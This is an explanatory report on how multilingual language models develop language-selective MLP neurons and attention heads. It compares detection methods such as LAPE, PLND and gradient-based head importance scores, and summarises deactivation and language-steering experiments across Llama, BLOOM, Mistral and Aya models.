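# Language-specialised neurons and attention heads in multilingual language models, and how training changes them

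## Neurons, attention heads and what it means for languages to share them

A multilingual language model is a neural network that predicts text in several languages with a single set of weights. The usual design doesn't reserve any part of the network for a particular language, but training produces neurons that fire mostly on text in one language and attention heads that matter more for predicting some languages than others. Researchers study these language-specialised parts to learn how one network handles many languages. Changes in these parts during training might also show whether the model is coming to process the languages more similarly or keeping them separate.

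A part of a model is *language-selective* if it is active, or scores as important, mainly for one or a few languages. This is a statistical property and doesn't imply that the part has a particular function. A part is *language-specific* if the model needs it mainly for one language. Establishing this requires an intervention, in which researchers set the part's output to zero (*deactivation*) and check which languages the model then handles worse. Much of the literature uses "language-specific" for both.

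### How a transformer processes a token

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, also called an MLP block. Each block computes a new vector and adds it to the token's current one.

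Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. No block can overwrite it; a block can only cancel something by adding its negative. After the last layer a final matrix turns the total into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. (A normalisation step rescales the vector before each block, which makes no difference to the argument here.)

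An *attention head* is one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention block and move information between token positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position *i* as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at an earlier or current position *j*. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one and determine how much each position contributes, while the matrices $W_V W_O$ determine what the head copies from that position. For example, in the French phrase *la maison blanche*, a head could carry the gender of *maison* to the position where the model must predict *blanche* or *blanc*. Such a head would be less useful in English, where adjectives don't agree with their nouns.

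The MLP block works on each position separately. Most of the models in this literature use a gated version,

$$h = (\mathrm{act}(xW_1) * xW_3)\,W_2$$

where *x* is the residual stream at one position, the asterisk multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and "act" is a simple non-linear function. The design comes from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, who found that it lowered prediction error at equal size and credited its success to "divine benevolence" for want of an explanation. Developers took it up anyway: *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that use the SwiGLU variant.

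An *MLP neuron* is one entry of the vector inside the brackets. Neuron *j* has a column in $W_1$ and a column in $W_3$, which determine its value for this token. It also has a row in $W_2$, a fixed output vector that the neuron multiplies by its value and adds to the residual stream. The block's output is the sum of these contributions. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts about 352,000 such neurons in Llama-2 7B, or roughly 11,000 per layer.

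Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active when its gate, $\mathrm{act}(xW_1)$, is above zero, and this report does the same. This convention leaves out the other factor, $xW_3$, which can be positive or negative, so a neuron that is active on two texts may push the residual stream in opposite directions. Papers also define "neuron" differently. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) uses the word for the product of the two factors, and *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any row or column of a weight matrix, including attention matrices. Percentages of "neurons" from these different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

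Because "act" operates on each neuron separately, each neuron is a distinct unit, and it makes sense to ask whether neuron 512 of layer 3 is active in both French and English. The residual stream has no such units. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So for the residual stream, the useful question is whether two texts produce vectors that point in the same direction.

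### Three claims behind the word "shared"

When a paper reports that two languages share something inside a model, it can mean that the same units are active in both languages. It can also mean that the model depends on the same units for both, so that deactivating them impairs performance in both. Or it can mean that the model has a *shared representation*, meaning internal states that encode the same content in the same way whatever the language of the text. These claims are easy to confuse, and a toy case shows why they should be kept separate.

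Take two neurons whose output vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other. Suppose they take these values on two English words and on the French words for the same animal and building:

| Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| house | 9 | 1 |
| *maison* (house) | 1 | 9 |
| horse | 1 | 9 |
| *cheval* (horse) | 9 | 1 |

Both neurons are active on all four words, so counting active neurons reveals no difference between the languages. Both languages also need both neurons. Deactivating neuron 1, for example, removes most of the model's signal for "house" and for *cheval*. But the languages do not share an encoding at all. The state for *maison* is identical to the state for "horse", so a later layer that had learned from English to recognise houses would respond to *cheval* instead of *maison*.

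Suppose instead that neuron 3 fires on "house" and never on *maison*, that neuron 4 fires on *maison* and never on "house", and that the two have the same output vector. When their activations are equal, they add the same vector to the residual stream, so every later layer can treat the two words alike. The representation is then fully shared, even though the neurons are completely language-selective. They are also language-specific, since deactivating neuron 4 makes the model lose the French word but not the English one. This arrangement is plausible because the two words reach the model as different tokens with different vectors, and some component has to detect each of them before later layers can process them in the same way.

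A neuron can also be active on French text without being necessary for processing it. Later layers may not use the vector it adds, or another neuron may supply the same vector. In either case, deactivating the neuron doesn't affect the model's performance on French.

Identical states are a stricter standard than a real model could meet, because the model also has to keep track of which language to write. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, offer a more workable version, in which a state splits into a content part and a language part:

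$$h(\text{capital of Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}$$
$$h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}$$

On this reading, "encoded in the same way" means that the Ottawa term is the same vector in both lines. Schut and colleagues blended the states of two languages in varying proportions and let the model continue from the blend. Accuracy was generally between the accuracies of the two languages. This is consistent with the formula but doesn't prove it, because if the languages used two unrelated vectors for Ottawa, a blend would contain both at reduced strength, and the model might still answer correctly.

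Papers often treat shared units as evidence of shared encoding. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) finds the 500 neurons most selective for a given concept in each language, then computes the fraction that two languages have in common. The overlap is about one sixth, which the paper takes as a sign of substantial cross-lingual representation sharing. This is better evidence than a count of active neurons, because the neurons are selective for a concept and two other measures (correlation and mutual information) developed along with the overlap. But the overlap by itself measures only shared units. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that models trained separately on different languages arrive at similar arrangements of meaning. These models have no neurons in common, so similar encoding evidently doesn't require shared units.

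### The three-stage picture

If some parts of a model are specific to single languages and others are shared by all, the two kinds may sit in different layers. In early 2024, several groups proposed versions of this idea, in which the early layers process the input language, the middle layers work on content in a space common to all languages, and the last layers turn the result into words of the output language.

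Zhao and colleagues call the stages understanding, task-solving and generating. In their account, the model converts the query into English, solves the task in English and then converts back to the original language. In the middle stage, they say, attention does the reasoning and the MLP blocks supply knowledge that remains multilingual. Tang and colleagues arrived at this picture by studying neurons. They used LAPE, a score that is low for a neuron active in only a few languages, to identify language-specific neurons, and found them concentrated in the bottom and top layers. They suggested that the bottom layers need these neurons to map each language into a common space, and the top layers need them to map back into each language's vocabulary.

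In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) decoded the intermediate states of Llama-2 models early into words, and from the results they describe an input space, a concept space and an output space. About 90% of Llama-2's training text was English, and they argue that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model translates into English first. Schut and colleagues disagree, and conclude from longer generated texts that the middle space is English-centric. Wendler and colleagues cite earlier work, from 2020 and 2021, that found language-specific early layers followed by a language-neutral space in encoder models such as multilingual BERT, which represent text but do not generate it.

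Nobody has settled where the stages begin and end. In the 80-layer Llama-2 70B, Wendler and colleagues put the boundaries after layers 40 and 70, so the output stage takes up an eighth of the network. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) divides a 24-layer model into blocks of ten, six and eight layers, so the output stage takes up a third. It is also unclear when the stages form. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) treats the three stages as the field's working account, and notes that little is known about how shared spaces emerge during pretraining. The three stages are best treated as a hypothesis to check against later evidence.

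This picture implies that something must move a state into the common space and out again, and Tezuka and Inoue looked for the neurons that do this. They scored each neuron by how much closer its contribution alone brought the state to a target point. For entry into the middle layers, the target was the average state over English sentences and their translations. For exit, it was the average state of the language in question. A sentence and its translation normally produce more similar states than two unrelated sentences do. Deactivating the 1,000 highest-scoring entry neurons in Llama-3 8B, about 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced this difference, while deactivating 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

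The entry neurons were mostly not language-selective. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much activation depends on language, they scored 0.05 or less for Dutch, Italian and Korean, and 0.16 for Japanese. The exit neurons scored between 0.16 and 0.25. Tezuka and Inoue assumed that the common space is the English one, but their plots show Japanese and Korean never fully merging into it, so the result depends partly on that assumption. Still, it suggests that a search for language-selective neurons will find the neurons for leaving the common space more readily than those for entering it.

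### Training methods

A model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, and the studies discussed later compare several ways of doing so.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues training a model on prompts paired with example answers, which people or another model wrote in advance. The model learns to reproduce each answer token by token, usually with no penalty for mispredicting the prompt.

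*Preference optimisation* trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Its most common algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It measures this change against a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the new model from changing too much.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method, so the model learns from answers it generates itself. For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers, and a reward function scores them, for instance by checking the final result of a sum. Training makes answers that score above their group's average more probable and the others less probable.

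*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) limits which changes training can make, and developers can combine it with any of these methods. It freezes the original weight matrices and learns a correction for each chosen matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

All of these methods can change which neurons fire on which languages, but making fewer parts of a model language-selective doesn't necessarily make its representations more shared. Suppose a model begins with neurons 3 and 4, the separate detectors for "house" and *maison*. If further training merges them into one neuron that fires on both words, selectivity falls but the representation is exactly as shared as before. If training instead replaces them with neurons 1 and 2 from the table, selectivity falls just as much, but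 the shared representation is lost. Real training may well follow neither course, and in practice a fall in selectivity could be a good sign that content is merging.

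## Finding language-selective neurons from their activations

To find out whether training makes a model's neurons less language-selective, researchers usually score selectivity with language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. LAPE is calculated only from how often each neuron is active on text in each language.

### LAPE step by step

Tang and colleagues ran several models on Wikipedia articles, using 100 million tokens per language. For each MLP neuron, they recorded $p_k$, the share of tokens in language *k* on which the neuron was active.

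The shares for different languages don't add up to one, so the next step divides each of them by their total. LAPE is the entropy of the result:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{m=1}^{l} p_m} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{l} p'_k \log p'_k$$

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. It is zero for a neuron active on only one language and reaches its maximum, $\log l$, for a neuron active equally often on all $l$ languages.

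A neuron might have activation probabilities of 0.60 on French, 0.05 on English and 0.05 on Chinese. Dividing each by their total, 0.70, gives normalised values of 0.857, 0.071 and 0.071. With natural logarithms, the French term contributes 0.13 and the other two contribute 0.19 each, for an entropy of about 0.51 nats. The maximum for three languages is 1.10 nats. A neuron that is active on 60% of both French and English tokens and on 5% of Chinese tokens has an entropy of 0.83 nats.

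If the first neuron's probabilities were ten times smaller, at 0.06, 0.005 and 0.005, its entropy would still be 0.51, because normalisation removes the factor of ten. But the neuron would be inactive on 94% of French tokens, and with rates this low, a few unusual documents could produce the whole difference between languages.

Tang and colleagues therefore added a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in Llama-2 70B. A neuron qualifies only if its probability exceeds the threshold in at least one language, and it is assigned to every language in which it does. At that threshold, the neuron at 0.60 counts as French and the one at 0.06 is excluded. The final set consists of the lowest-scoring neurons, up to 1% of all neurons in the model.

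A threshold this high also removes neurons that many people would call French. The neuron that is active only on *maison* has an entropy of zero, the best possible score, but it fails because *maison* makes up a tiny fraction of French text. The neurons that pass are active on more than half of all tokens in a language, almost regardless of the words, so they are more likely to mark the language of a text than to handle a particular word or grammar rule.

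LAPE also depends on the ratios between a neuron's activation rates in different languages. A neuron that is active on 95% of French tokens and 50% of English and Chinese tokens scores 1.05, close to the maximum of 1.10, so LAPE won't select it even though it is clearly more active on French. LAPE also won't select a neuron that is active on 60% of tokens in six languages and never in a seventh, because it scores 1.79 against a maximum of 1.95.

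A variant uses the average size of a neuron's activations instead of how often it activates. Tang and colleagues tried this and found that it separated languages less cleanly, since deactivating the "Indonesian" neurons it selected also damaged the model's Spanish.

### Three other definitions

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated every neuron as a language classifier. They took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of each text. To score a neuron for French, they sorted all 3,000 texts by this average and checked how well the French texts separated from the rest.

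The score is *average precision*. For each French text in the sorted list, one calculates the fraction of texts up to and including it that are French, then averages these fractions. The score is 1 if all 500 French texts are at the top, about 0.17 (the share of French texts in the collection) if the order is random, and about 0.09 if they are all at the bottom. Kojima and colleagues selected the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, reasoning that a neuron whose output reliably drops on French text identifies French just as well as one whose output rises.

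This definition covers the two kinds of neuron that LAPE misses. A neuron that is inactive only on French can be among the bottom 1,000, and one whose output rises on French can be among the top 1,000, even if it is also active on other languages. But because every language is assigned exactly 2,000 neurons, the method can't show whether some languages have more than others.

Kojima and colleagues' method also covers more of the model. They count 1.36 million neurons in Llama-2 7B, nearly four times as many as Tang and colleagues. This total matches the number of outputs from all seven weight matrices in each layer, including four in the attention block.

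Zhao and colleagues measured effect instead of activity. Their method, parallel language-specific neuron detection (PLND), scores a neuron *N* on a document *c* by how much the layer's output changes when the neuron's parameters are set to zero:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(N \mid c) = \lVert T_{\setminus N}(h) - T(h) \rVert_2$$

Here *h* is the state entering the layer, *T* is the layer, and $T_{\setminus N}$ is the same layer without the neuron. Testing every neuron separately would take far too long. Removing an MLP neuron removes only its own contribution, so its importance on a single token can be computed directly as the size of its activation times the length of its output vector. In the attention block, Zhao and colleagues approximate the effect of removing parts of the matrices that determine the attention weights.

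PLND classifies a neuron as French-specific if its importance reaches a fixed cutoff on every document in a French collection. This definition doesn't compare languages, so a neuron that matters for all text will be in the French, German and Chinese sets, and the overlap is found only by comparing the sets afterwards. Zhao and colleagues report that neurons common to all their languages make up 0.02% of the total. The score also measures only a neuron's effect on its own layer's output, so a neuron can score highly even if later layers don't use the change it makes.

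Still, PLND accounts for the length of the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream, and LAPE does not. If two neurons are active equally often, LAPE gives them the same score even when one adds a much longer vector than the other.

Another complication is that many neurons are highly active on several languages but not on all. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, argue that a two-way split between language-specific and general neurons misclassifies these, and they propose a third class. Their score starts from LAPE and subtracts a bonus for high activity:

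$$\mathrm{score} = -\sum_{k=1}^{l} p'_k \log p'_k \;-\; \lambda \max_k p_k$$

The bonus can raise the ranking of a neuron that is very active on several languages. Take the earlier French neuron (0.60, 0.05, 0.05) and a shared neuron at 0.90 on French, 0.90 on English and 0.05 on Chinese. By entropy alone, the French neuron ranks well ahead, with 0.51 against 0.80 for the shared neuron. With the bonus at $\lambda = 1$, their scores become −0.09 and −0.10, so the shared neuron ranks slightly ahead.

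After selecting the lowest-scoring 1%, Zhang and colleagues count the languages in which a neuron's activation probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, again the 95th percentile:

$$N = \sum_{k=1}^{l} \mathbb{I}(p_k > \tau)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues call a neuron with *N* = 1 language-specific, though this means only that it is selective. They call a neuron with *N* between 2 and *l* − 1 language-related. General neurons are highly active on all *l* languages, and $\lambda$ is set automatically so that the selected 1% contains none of them.

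They measured activations on answers to maths problems in ten languages instead of on ordinary text, using Llama-2 and Mistral models that others had fine-tuned for mathematics. When they repeated this in one model with a second set of maths problems, 81% of the specific neurons and 92% of the related ones overlapped with the first result. This suggests that the choice of maths problems has little effect, but it doesn't show that the same neurons would be found using news articles or conversation.

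All four definitions favour neurons that respond consistently throughout a text. LAPE and the three-way division require activity on a large share of tokens, average precision uses a neuron's average activation over each text, and PLND requires importance on every document. Kojima and colleagues deliberately used the average instead of the maximum activation used by the method they adapted. The maximum suits a search for neurons that detect single words.

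### How many neurons each language has

The best-known counts come from Tang and colleagues, who identified about 23,000 language-selective neurons in Llama-2 70B, a model released in 2023. Their method fixes the total by always selecting 1% of the model's 2.29 million neurons, but it does not fix how many are assigned to each language. English had 836, while the other six languages had between 4,980 (Vietnamese) and 6,154 (Spanish).

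These figures add up to about 34,500, so each selected neuron belongs to one and a half languages on average. Under Zhang and colleagues' scheme, many of the neurons in the paper that made "language-specific neurons" a standard term would therefore count as language-related.

Llama-2's training text was overwhelmingly English, and each of the other six languages made up less than 0.2% of it. Among those six, the amount of text made little difference to the number of language-selective neurons. French had about five times as much text as Indonesian but almost the same number of neurons (6,082 for French and 6,106 for Indonesian).

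About 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the two writing systems share. Kojima and colleagues also found an unusually high overlap between these languages in Llama-2 7B, but not in XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model. In XGLM-564M, Chinese and Japanese shared 27 of their 2,000 neurons, fewer than the 93 shared by Chinese and French. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons from that model would share about 18, so the overlap for most language pairs in XGLM was not far above chance. Shared characters can't fully explain the overlap between Chinese and Japanese, since the characters are the same in both models.

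Later work found much larger overlaps between closely related languages. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to four newer models and 21 languages. In Llama-3.1 8B, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, more than two thirds of each language's set. Chinese, Hindi and Tibetan had many neurons but shared few with languages written in the Latin alphabet. Language family is a plausible explanation for the overlap, but related languages also tend to share an alphabet and vocabulary, and these counts don't separate the two explanations.

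### Where in the model they are

In Llama-2 70B, the distribution of language-selective neurons across layers forms a skewed U. Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 in the second of 80 layers, but only about 100 in each layer from the fifth to the 47th. The number then rises gradually to more than 1,000 in each of the last four layers.

They compared this with how similar the model's internal states are for translations of the same text. The similarity rises quickly in the early layers, peaks and then declines, roughly the reverse of the neuron counts. This fits the three-stage picture, but it is weak evidence that the selective neurons move content into and out of a common space, because any other property that differs between the ends and the middle of the network would match the similarity curve just as well.

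Some later results show the same U-shaped pattern across layers. Zhang and colleagues found that specific and related neurons are common in the first layers, almost absent in the middle and common again towards the end. The number of general neurons is lowest just before the end, then rises sharply in the last layer. They therefore split the output stage into two parts, the first moving content towards the output language and the second choosing words from a vocabulary that all languages share.

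Newer models mostly do not follow this pattern. In Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Gurgurov and colleagues found few selective neurons in the first half of the network and many in layers 17 to 28, with a peak at layers 27 and 28. They found similar distributions in Mistral Nemo and in two sizes of Aya Expanse, a family built to support 23 languages. Tang and colleagues' data already contained an exception in BLOOM 7B, an explicitly multilingual model from 2022, where the first 20 of 30 layers account for fewer than 80 of about 6,000 assignments of neurons to languages.

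The early peak therefore appears only in some models, so the three-stage picture can't rest on it. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training data are responsible. Vocabulary size could also explain the difference. Llama-2 and the original Mistral 7B have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, so they break many non-English words into small fragments, which their early layers may have to reassemble. Llama-3.1 and BLOOM have larger vocabularies, with roughly 128,000 and 250,000 tokens. This explanation would fit the LAPE results in all of these models, but a proper test would need models that differ only in vocabulary.

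Where language-specific neurons appear also depends on the method used to find them. Kojima and colleagues report peaks at both ends of the network in every model they studied, including small versions of BLOOM, whereas LAPE finds no early peak in the 7B version. PLND gives a third pattern. Using it on Mistral 7B, Zhao and colleagues found that the number of language-specific neurons falls in the middle layers of the attention blocks but stays about level through the MLP blocks, which are the only parts LAPE covers. The MLP count probably stays level because PLND doesn't exclude neurons that several languages use, and the middle layers have many of these.

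### Why English has so few

The low count of language-selective neurons for English is the most stable result in this literature. The table gives LAPE counts at the 1% cutoff. The BLOOM counts are sums over the layers that Tang and colleagues list, and the last four rows come from Gurgurov and colleagues.

| Model | Languages compared | English | Lowest other count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
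| Llama-2 70B | 7 | 836 | 4,980 (Vietnamese) | 6,154 (Spanish) |
| BLOOM 7B | 6 | 445 | 551 (Vietnamese) | 2,823 (Indonesian) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21 | 61 | 269 (French) | 1,492 (Tibetan) |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 21 | 32 | 130 (German) | 1,153 (Tibetan) |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 21 | 55 | 181 (Dutch) | 1,636 (Tibetan) |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 21 | 51 | 235 (Dutch) | 1,107 (Tibetan) |

Zhang and colleagues found the same with their three-way division. In a maths model based on Mistral, English had 46 specific neurons and 603 related ones, while the other nine languages averaged 613 specific and 2,006 related.

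Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it is the model's dominant language. Results from BLOOM give this some support, since English made up only a third of its training text and the gap in neuron counts nearly closes. Apart from Vietnamese, the languages with more text in BLOOM have fewer neurons: 445 for English, 653 for Chinese, 680 for French, 918 for Spanish and 2,823 for Indonesian, which had the least text.

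Zhang and colleagues interpret the low count of English-specific neurons in almost the opposite way. In their account, the model has many neurons for English, but nearly all other languages use them too, because English serves as a pivot between languages. A neuron that is highly active on English and equally active on every other language has the maximum possible entropy, so it is counted as general rather than English-specific.

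Zhao and colleagues conclude that English has more language-specific neurons than other languages, which seems to contradict the low count. They inferred indirectly that the English set must be large, because other languages' neurons overlap relatively little with it, but a low overlap can also mean that the sets have little in common. Even if they are right about the size, their result may not conflict with LAPE's. PLND doesn't penalise a neuron for being important in several languages, so if English relies on neurons that other languages also use, PLND would assign them to English and LAPE would not.

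Results with a looser cutoff also suggest that English neurons are widely shared. When Gurgurov and colleagues raised the cutoff in Llama-3.1 from 1% to 5% of neurons, the English count rose from 61 to 151, while every other language had at least 1,484. So English doesn't have many moderately selective neurons just beyond the 1% cutoff. If neurons are about as active on English as on other languages, roughly 23,000 exceed the activation threshold on English, and nearly all of these must also be active on many other languages.

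English may also owe its position to its share of the training data rather than to anything about the language itself. Zhao and colleagues examined Chinese Llama, a Llama model trained further on Chinese. When they decoded its middle layers into words, the words were mostly Chinese whatever the language of the prompt. They also report that the model lacked language-specific neurons. However, this is a single model, and it had become worse at languages other than Chinese, which may partly explain why it lacked such neurons.

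Tang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that deactivating the English neurons barely affects performance in English. This would happen whether the model needs few neurons for English or LAPE has missed most of the ones it uses, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to deactivate general neurons and check whether performance drops more in English than in other languages.

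The number of selective neurons is a poor guide to how well a model performs in a language. Tibetan has the highest count in all four newer models. Yet on reading questions with four possible answers, where guessing would get 25% right, Llama-3.1 gets 32% in Tibetan and 85% in English. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the high counts for languages outside the Latin alphabet to the complexity of their scripts. Tibetan letters also hardly ever occur in text in the other 20 languages, so a neuron that responds only to those letters would be almost perfectly selective.

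## Finding attention heads that matter for one language

LAPE relies on whether an MLP neuron's gate is above zero, but attention heads have no such threshold. A head outputs a vector at every position, and because its attention weights always add up to one, it copies information from some position even when none of it is useful. Researchers therefore estimate a head's importance from the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. For each token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

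### From masking a head to a gradient

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, start from a simple experiment: set a head's output to zero and see how much the loss rises on text in one language. For head *h* and a collection of texts $X_c$ in language *c*, the importance is

$$\mathrm{Imp}_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_c}\left[\mathcal{L}(x \mid h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(x)\right]$$

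This requires a separate run through the texts for every head. Aya-23-8B, which Cohere built for 23 languages, has 1,024 heads, so each language would take more than a thousand runs. Liu and colleagues replace these runs with a single forward and backward pass.

They multiply each head's output by a mask parameter *m*, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is off. The gradient $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial m$ is the rate at which the loss changes as one turns the head slightly up or down. If the loss followed a straight line all the way from *m* = 1 to *m* = 0, switching the head off would change it by

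$$\mathcal{L}(m{=}0) - \mathcal{L}(m{=}1) \approx (0 - 1)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m}$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, and one backward pass yields the gradient for every head at once.

A negative gradient means that turning the head up lowers the loss, so removing it should do harm. The language attention head importance score (LAHIS) takes the size of the estimated change and counts it only on texts where the gradient is negative:

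$$\mathrm{LAHIS}_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_c}\left[\,\left|m\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m}\right| \cdot \mathbb{I}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m} < 0\right)\right]$$

Suppose a head has gradients of −0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 on four French texts. Removing it should leave the average loss unchanged, since it helps on two texts as much as it hurts on the other two. Its LAHIS is still 0.15, because the two positive gradients count as zero. LAHIS measures how much a head helps without subtracting how much it hurts, so a high score doesn't guarantee that removing the head would make the model worse.

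### What the gradient can miss

The main weakness of the gradient estimate is that it assumes the loss changes in a straight line as a head is weakened. For example, a model might be choosing between two words. Without a certain head, the wrong word scores 5 points higher (before the model converts scores into probabilities), and the head adds 10 points to the right one. With the head on, the right word has a probability of 99.3%, and weakening the head slightly makes almost no difference. The gradient is about −0.07, so the estimated rise in loss from removing the head is 0.07. The actual rise would be 5.0, because the probability of the right word would fall to 0.7%.

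This could matter especially for languages. In the middle of a Chinese article, a model is usually nearly certain that the next word is Chinese. A head that produces this certainty might have a very small gradient and a low LAHIS, even though the model would switch to English without it.

*AtP* (2024) describes a related problem with using gradients to estimate the effect of replacing part of a model's internal state. These estimates rate many important components as unimportant, especially queries and keys, the vectors a head compares to set its attention weights. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, small changes to these vectors barely change the weights, but a large change can. Masking a head's output avoids this problem for the head's own attention weights, but not for later heads whose weights depend on that output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still describes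 whether such first-order estimates are adequate as an open problem.

LAHIS and direct masking can both miss redundant heads, as can happen with neurons. If two heads supply the same information, both can receive low scores.

### Switching off the highest-scoring heads

Liu and colleagues applied LAHIS to Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, using Wikipedia text. In each language, a few heads scored far higher than the rest. Many of these heads were the same in every language, because LAHIS, like PLND, doesn't compare languages.

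These *language-general heads* are the ones that rank in the top 4% of heads for every language in Aya, or the top 19% in Llama. They make up about 1% of all heads in Aya and 5% in Llama. Because the cutoffs differ, these percentages can't be used to tell which model shares more heads across languages. Later studies of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use a pairwise version of this comparison, called head overlap.

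Deactivating the general heads made the models' summaries of news articles worse. In Aya, the average F1 score, which measures similarity to a reference summary, fell from 78.5 to 66.2, but only to 77.7 when the same number of random heads were deactivated. In Llama, it fell from 66.3 to 49.6, while deactivating random heads made no difference. Some outputs became repetitive or meaningless. The damage varied by language. In Aya, the score fell by 20 points in Indonesian but by less than 2 in Hindi. Either Aya hardly needs these heads to summarise in Hindi, or the F1 score isn't sensitive enough in Hindi to detect the damage.

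Next, Liu and colleagues took the top 2% of heads for each language, leaving out the general ones, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so higher is worse. The table gives results for English and for the language with the largest proportional increase in perplexity in each model.

| Model | Language | All heads on | Random heads off | Language's own heads off |
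|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Aya-23-8B | Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral-7B | English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 |
| Mistral-7B | Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |

The Chinese result corresponds to an extra loss of 0.49 per token, compared with 0.03 for random heads. English has the smallest proportional increase in all three models, between 13% and 20%. This resembles the low count of English neurons and leaves the same question open, because Liu and colleagues excluded the general heads, and English may rely mostly on those.

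Liu and colleagues also deactivated each language's heads and measured the effect on every other language. Perplexity in almost every language rose most when its own heads were deactivated. But for the Chinese heads, for example, to be language-specific, deactivating them must also harm Chinese more than it harms other languages. The same measurements can be used to check this, but they are raw increases in perplexity, which are hard to compare across languages. Aya's perplexity is 2.89 on Hindi and 11.2 on Portuguese, so the same proportional increase looks almost four times as large in Portuguese.

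Still, this is good evidence that some heads are language-specific in these models, because it combines a score with a deactivation test across languages. A stricter test would draw the random heads from the same layers as the high-scoring heads, which are mostly in the lower layers, where any damage passes through the rest of the network. It would also use text from outside Wikipedia, which supplied the text for both the scores and the perplexity test.

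### Steering the model towards a language

Strengthening or deactivating heads can also change which language a model takes its answer from. Liu and colleagues wrote prompts that gave Alice one occupation in one language, then a different occupation in another, and asked in English what she did. The models tended to choose the second answer, which was closer to the question. Strengthening the heads for the first language, or deactivating those for the second, raised the share of answers from the first text by about 10 percentage points. This figure is probably optimistic, since they tried several strengths and reported the most effective.

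The effect on output language was larger. Mistral-7B often summarises foreign-language articles in English, even when the prompt is in the article's language. Deactivating between 1% and 5% of heads, chosen for their importance to English, made all of its summaries come out in the right language:

| Article language | Correct language before | Correct language after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
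| Spanish | 67% | 100% | 57.4 | 71.7 |
| Vietnamese | 35% | 100% | 50.2 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 74% | 100% | 70.2 | 85.6 |
| Japanese | 99% | 100% | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Thai | 78% | 100% | 59.0 | 69.1 |

The gain in F1 probably comes mostly from the change of language, because an English summary can't match a Vietnamese reference well. Japanese summaries were already nearly all in Japanese, and their score didn't change. Liu and colleagues don't report results for random heads in this experiment, so it is unclear how many other sets of heads would have had the same effect.

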